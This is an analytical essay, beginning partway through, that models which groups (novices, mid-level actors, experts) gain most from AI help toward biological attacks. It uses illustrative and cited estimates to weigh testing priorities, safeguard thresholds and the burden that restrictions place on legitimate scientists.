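| Tasks in a row | Novice's gain | Expert's gain | Expert's gain as a multiple of the novice's |
|---|---|---|---|
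| 1 | 8.6 points | 12.6 points | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 points | 17.5 points | 12 |
| 3 | 0.19 points | 18.2 points | 94 |
| 4 | 0.025 points | 16.9 points | about 680 |
| 5 | 0.003 points | 14.8 points | about 4,700 |

With equal intent and equal harm, novices add more risk if the project has up to four tasks, and experts add more if it has five.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found the same pattern in a more general model. They gave each attacker a level of "power", with a few attackers having a lot and most having very little. The chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, rising from near zero for weak attackers to near certainty for strong ones. They found that if an attack did happen, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely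 source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one has the most effect on who can succeed.

An AI model that removes a step could therefore matter more than one that makes every step slightly easier. Help with an already easy step would change little. Whether a model removes steps for novices is a separate question from whether it helps experts more on the steps that remain.

Multiplying the average novice's chances at each step probably understates the risk from novices, though. Righetti notes that people who succeed at one hard step are likely to be more capable than average, so they also have a better chance at the next. Among 300 would-be attackers, the most capable few would account for most of the successes, and a trial's average result is a poor guide to how they would do. OpenAI's outside testers had such people in mind when they singled out inventive and persistent novices.

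Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world is so much harder than the other steps that only well-resourced people who intend harm could cause a global catastrophe. He thinks no AI could work this out from an organism's design, because the answer depends mostly on surroundings that nobody has measured. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement. His argument is about novel threats, and it is much less reassuring about known ones, because those have already been tested in nature.

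### The people in the middle

People with mid-level skills could be the main source of added risk, rather than novices or experts. The following example, again with invented numbers, includes such a group and assumes a project so hard that novices hardly ever finish it.

| Group | People | People with intent | Gain from AI | Extra successes if each tries once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 million | 300 | 0.01 points | 0.03 |
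| Mid-level actors | 5 million | 5 | 5 points | 0.25 |
| Experts | 200,000 | 0.2 | 10 points | 0.02 |

The mid-level actors gain half as much as the experts but add more than ten times the risk. With these group sizes, the mid-level actors add the most risk as long as their gain is more than a twenty-fifth of the experts' and more than 60 times the novices'. If a better model gave novices a gain of 0.1 points, they would add slightly more risk than the mid-level actors.

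In his report, Righetti makes a similar calculation with numbers from case studies, comparisons with other kinds of violence, and surveys. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who might try to start an epidemic with a known virus. He counts only people who could afford the attempt. He imagines a future AI model that enables another 10% of STEM graduates to do the laboratory work and helps with planning, and he assumes that the same model would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates. The last two columns below are products of his central estimates.

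| Group (worldwide) | People | Could do the laboratory work, without and with AI | Successful attacks per 1,000 years, without AI | Successful attacks per 1,000 years, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 6 | 12 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 2 | 34 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.5 | 10 |

Without AI, most of the risk comes from the biologists. The biologists gain 20 points with AI and the STEM graduates gain only 10, but the graduates account for about two-thirds of the extra attacks.

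Part of this result comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many non-biologists would try once AI had made success more likely. If intent stayed the same, the graduates would still add the most, and they would need to gain only about 4 points to match the risk added by the biologists' 20. (Many of these graduates are engineers and the like, who count as novices in this report, so the group isn't purely mid-level.)

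The estimates are very rough. In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, but the 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.2% and 0.6% for the same two figures, a threefold increase compared with Righetti's roughly sevenfold one.

Nobody has shown that a real model gives graduates a 10-point gain, but Active Site's trial doesn't rule one out. At the top of its confidence interval, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 17%, or nearly 11 points, although on easier work than Righetti has in mind. A gain for the general public would be even harder to detect. A trial would need about 2,000 people, far more than Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

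### Do expert gains come first?

Some people think companies should measure experts' gains even if novices pose the larger risk. If experts are better at using a model, they should be able to benefit from a new ability as soon as the model has it. They may have been benefiting for years by the time an untrained person can finish a difficult project with a model's help, so a company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would get its warning very late.

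Events in 2024 and 2025 loosely fit this order. Experts told OpenAI in 2024 that o1 helped them, while the novices in Active Site's trial showed no clear gain in the summer of 2025. But the experts were giving opinions about written answers, and the novices were working in a laboratory. Novices were already gaining a lot on written tests by 2025. Another reason to doubt the order is that weaker workers gained most in studies of office writing and customer support.

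The usual reply, that experts are too few to matter much, is a good one to the claim that experts are the main danger. It doesn't affect the claim about timing, because a group that adds little risk itself can still provide an early signal.

Another reply is that many experts don't need the help. Righetti cites an assessment by 12 specialists that highly skilled individuals already have a 55% to 75% chance of making a known virus, compared with 0% to 5% for novices. Someone who would succeed 65% of the time can gain at most 35 percentage points. But Righetti's own estimate for biologists with doctorates is only 20%, which leaves far more room for improvement, so the reply depends on an estimate that specialists disagree about. The reply is also weaker for novel threats, which even the best experts would struggle to create.

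I think the bigger problem is false alarms. Almost every new model makes experts somewhat more productive, as Anthropic found when it considered how literally to read CB-2. For experts' gains to be a useful warning, we would need to know how large a gain predicts trouble and how long afterwards novices catch up. Researchers could find out by giving both groups the same tasks with each new generation of models. The argument may be strongest for mid-level actors, who know enough to ask good questions but still have gaps in their knowledge that a model can fill.

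### What two attacks can tell us

People who worry about experts often cite two historical cases. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the cult had a virologist and, by an estimate Righetti cites, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The cult's subway attack, which killed 14 people, used sarin, a chemical weapon. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI's suspect was a senior researcher at the army's biodefence institute.

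These cases show that trained people sometimes intend mass harm, and that training and money don't guarantee success. They also suggest that AI would help some attackers much more than others. A model might have helped Aum correct a mistake, but it would probably have taught a career anthrax researcher very little.

We can't determine from past cases how often trained people will attack. If such attacks are rare and independent, two in a given period would be consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 per period, a thirtyfold range. We also can't conclude that novices lack intent, since an amateur who gives up after a month may leave no trace. For one category of poisoning plot, Righetti found public records of about one American case every three years, while some specialists believed the true number was more than ten a year.

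A larger database of 107 bioterrorist incidents up to 2017 doesn't settle the matter either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* describes it as "relatively meager", and all the incidents happened before language models could have changed who was able to attempt an attack. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted in CTC Sentinel (2022), expects the most significant new risks to come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups backed by hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. Her judgment is informed, but two past attacks are weak support for it.

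### Whom developers should test

Companies need large laboratory trials if novices add most of the risk, because a gain too small for a typical trial to detect could still matter when millions of people have it. If experts add most of the risk, tests that give a few skilled people plenty of time are more informative, and testers should assess how much more harmful AI could make the result as well as how often people succeed.

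The mid-level group seems the most neglected, yet the arithmetic suggests that even a modest gain for this group could outweigh a large one for experts.

A trial of mid-level actors should measure speed as well as success, because most attackers would soon give up, and working faster would make them more likely to succeed before they did. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, 32% would still be trying at three months and 8% at a year. The median forecaster in his survey gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 3.5% after six. If AI halved the time needed, someone who gave up at three months would have the six-month chance of success, which is more than four times as high.

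Groups need testing too, because a team can combine a mid-level biologist with someone who is very good at using AI, and tests of individuals won't show what such a team could do. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes a complaint from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson that companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

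### When safeguards should start

For known weapons, it makes sense to trigger safeguards when a model substantially helps people with modest training, as CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold are meant to do. A threshold that is met only when complete beginners succeed would miss the group that adds most risk in Righetti's scenario. Gains for experts could trigger more testing of everyone else. A false alarm would then do much less harm, because it would lead to unnecessary tests rather than unnecessary restrictions on a model.

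Novel weapons need a separate threshold because they could do far more harm and, if Montague's argument is right, only strong teams could develop them. A company can reach different conclusions about known and novel weapons. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. It judged that the risk from novel weapons would be low even if it released the model to everyone, though with substantial uncertainty.

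### Who bears the restrictions

Almost everyone affected by a safeguard is innocent. If one in a million of the 200,000 Americans with biology doctorates is an attacker, the expected number of attackers in the group is 0.2. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate users would block 2,000 people in the same group. Many biologists may see little point in such a filter. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most of the life scientists in a Swiss project rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

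If the danger comes mostly from novices, companies can spare biologists most of this trouble by checking their credentials and giving them fuller access. Credential checks are a poor defence against experts, though, since the suspect in the anthrax case would have passed them. A company that worries mainly about experts would have to monitor what vetted scientists do with the model, which is more intrusive. Montague opposes controls on large numbers of biologists and would rather have intelligence agencies look for the large research programmes that he thinks a catastrophic weapon requires.

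Righetti favours targeted safeguards that leave most scientific uses alone, such as filters on dangerous requests and tiered access. These safeguards work less well on models that anyone can download and modify, although he notes that technical protections for such models are emerging.

Mid-level users are the hardest to treat fairly. A graduate student at a little-known university or a technician at a small company may need a model's help more than a professor does, and have fewer credentials to show an AI company that asks for them. If people like them also account for much of the added risk, loosening the rules for them would make misuse more likely, while keeping the rules tight would deny legitimate users help they need.
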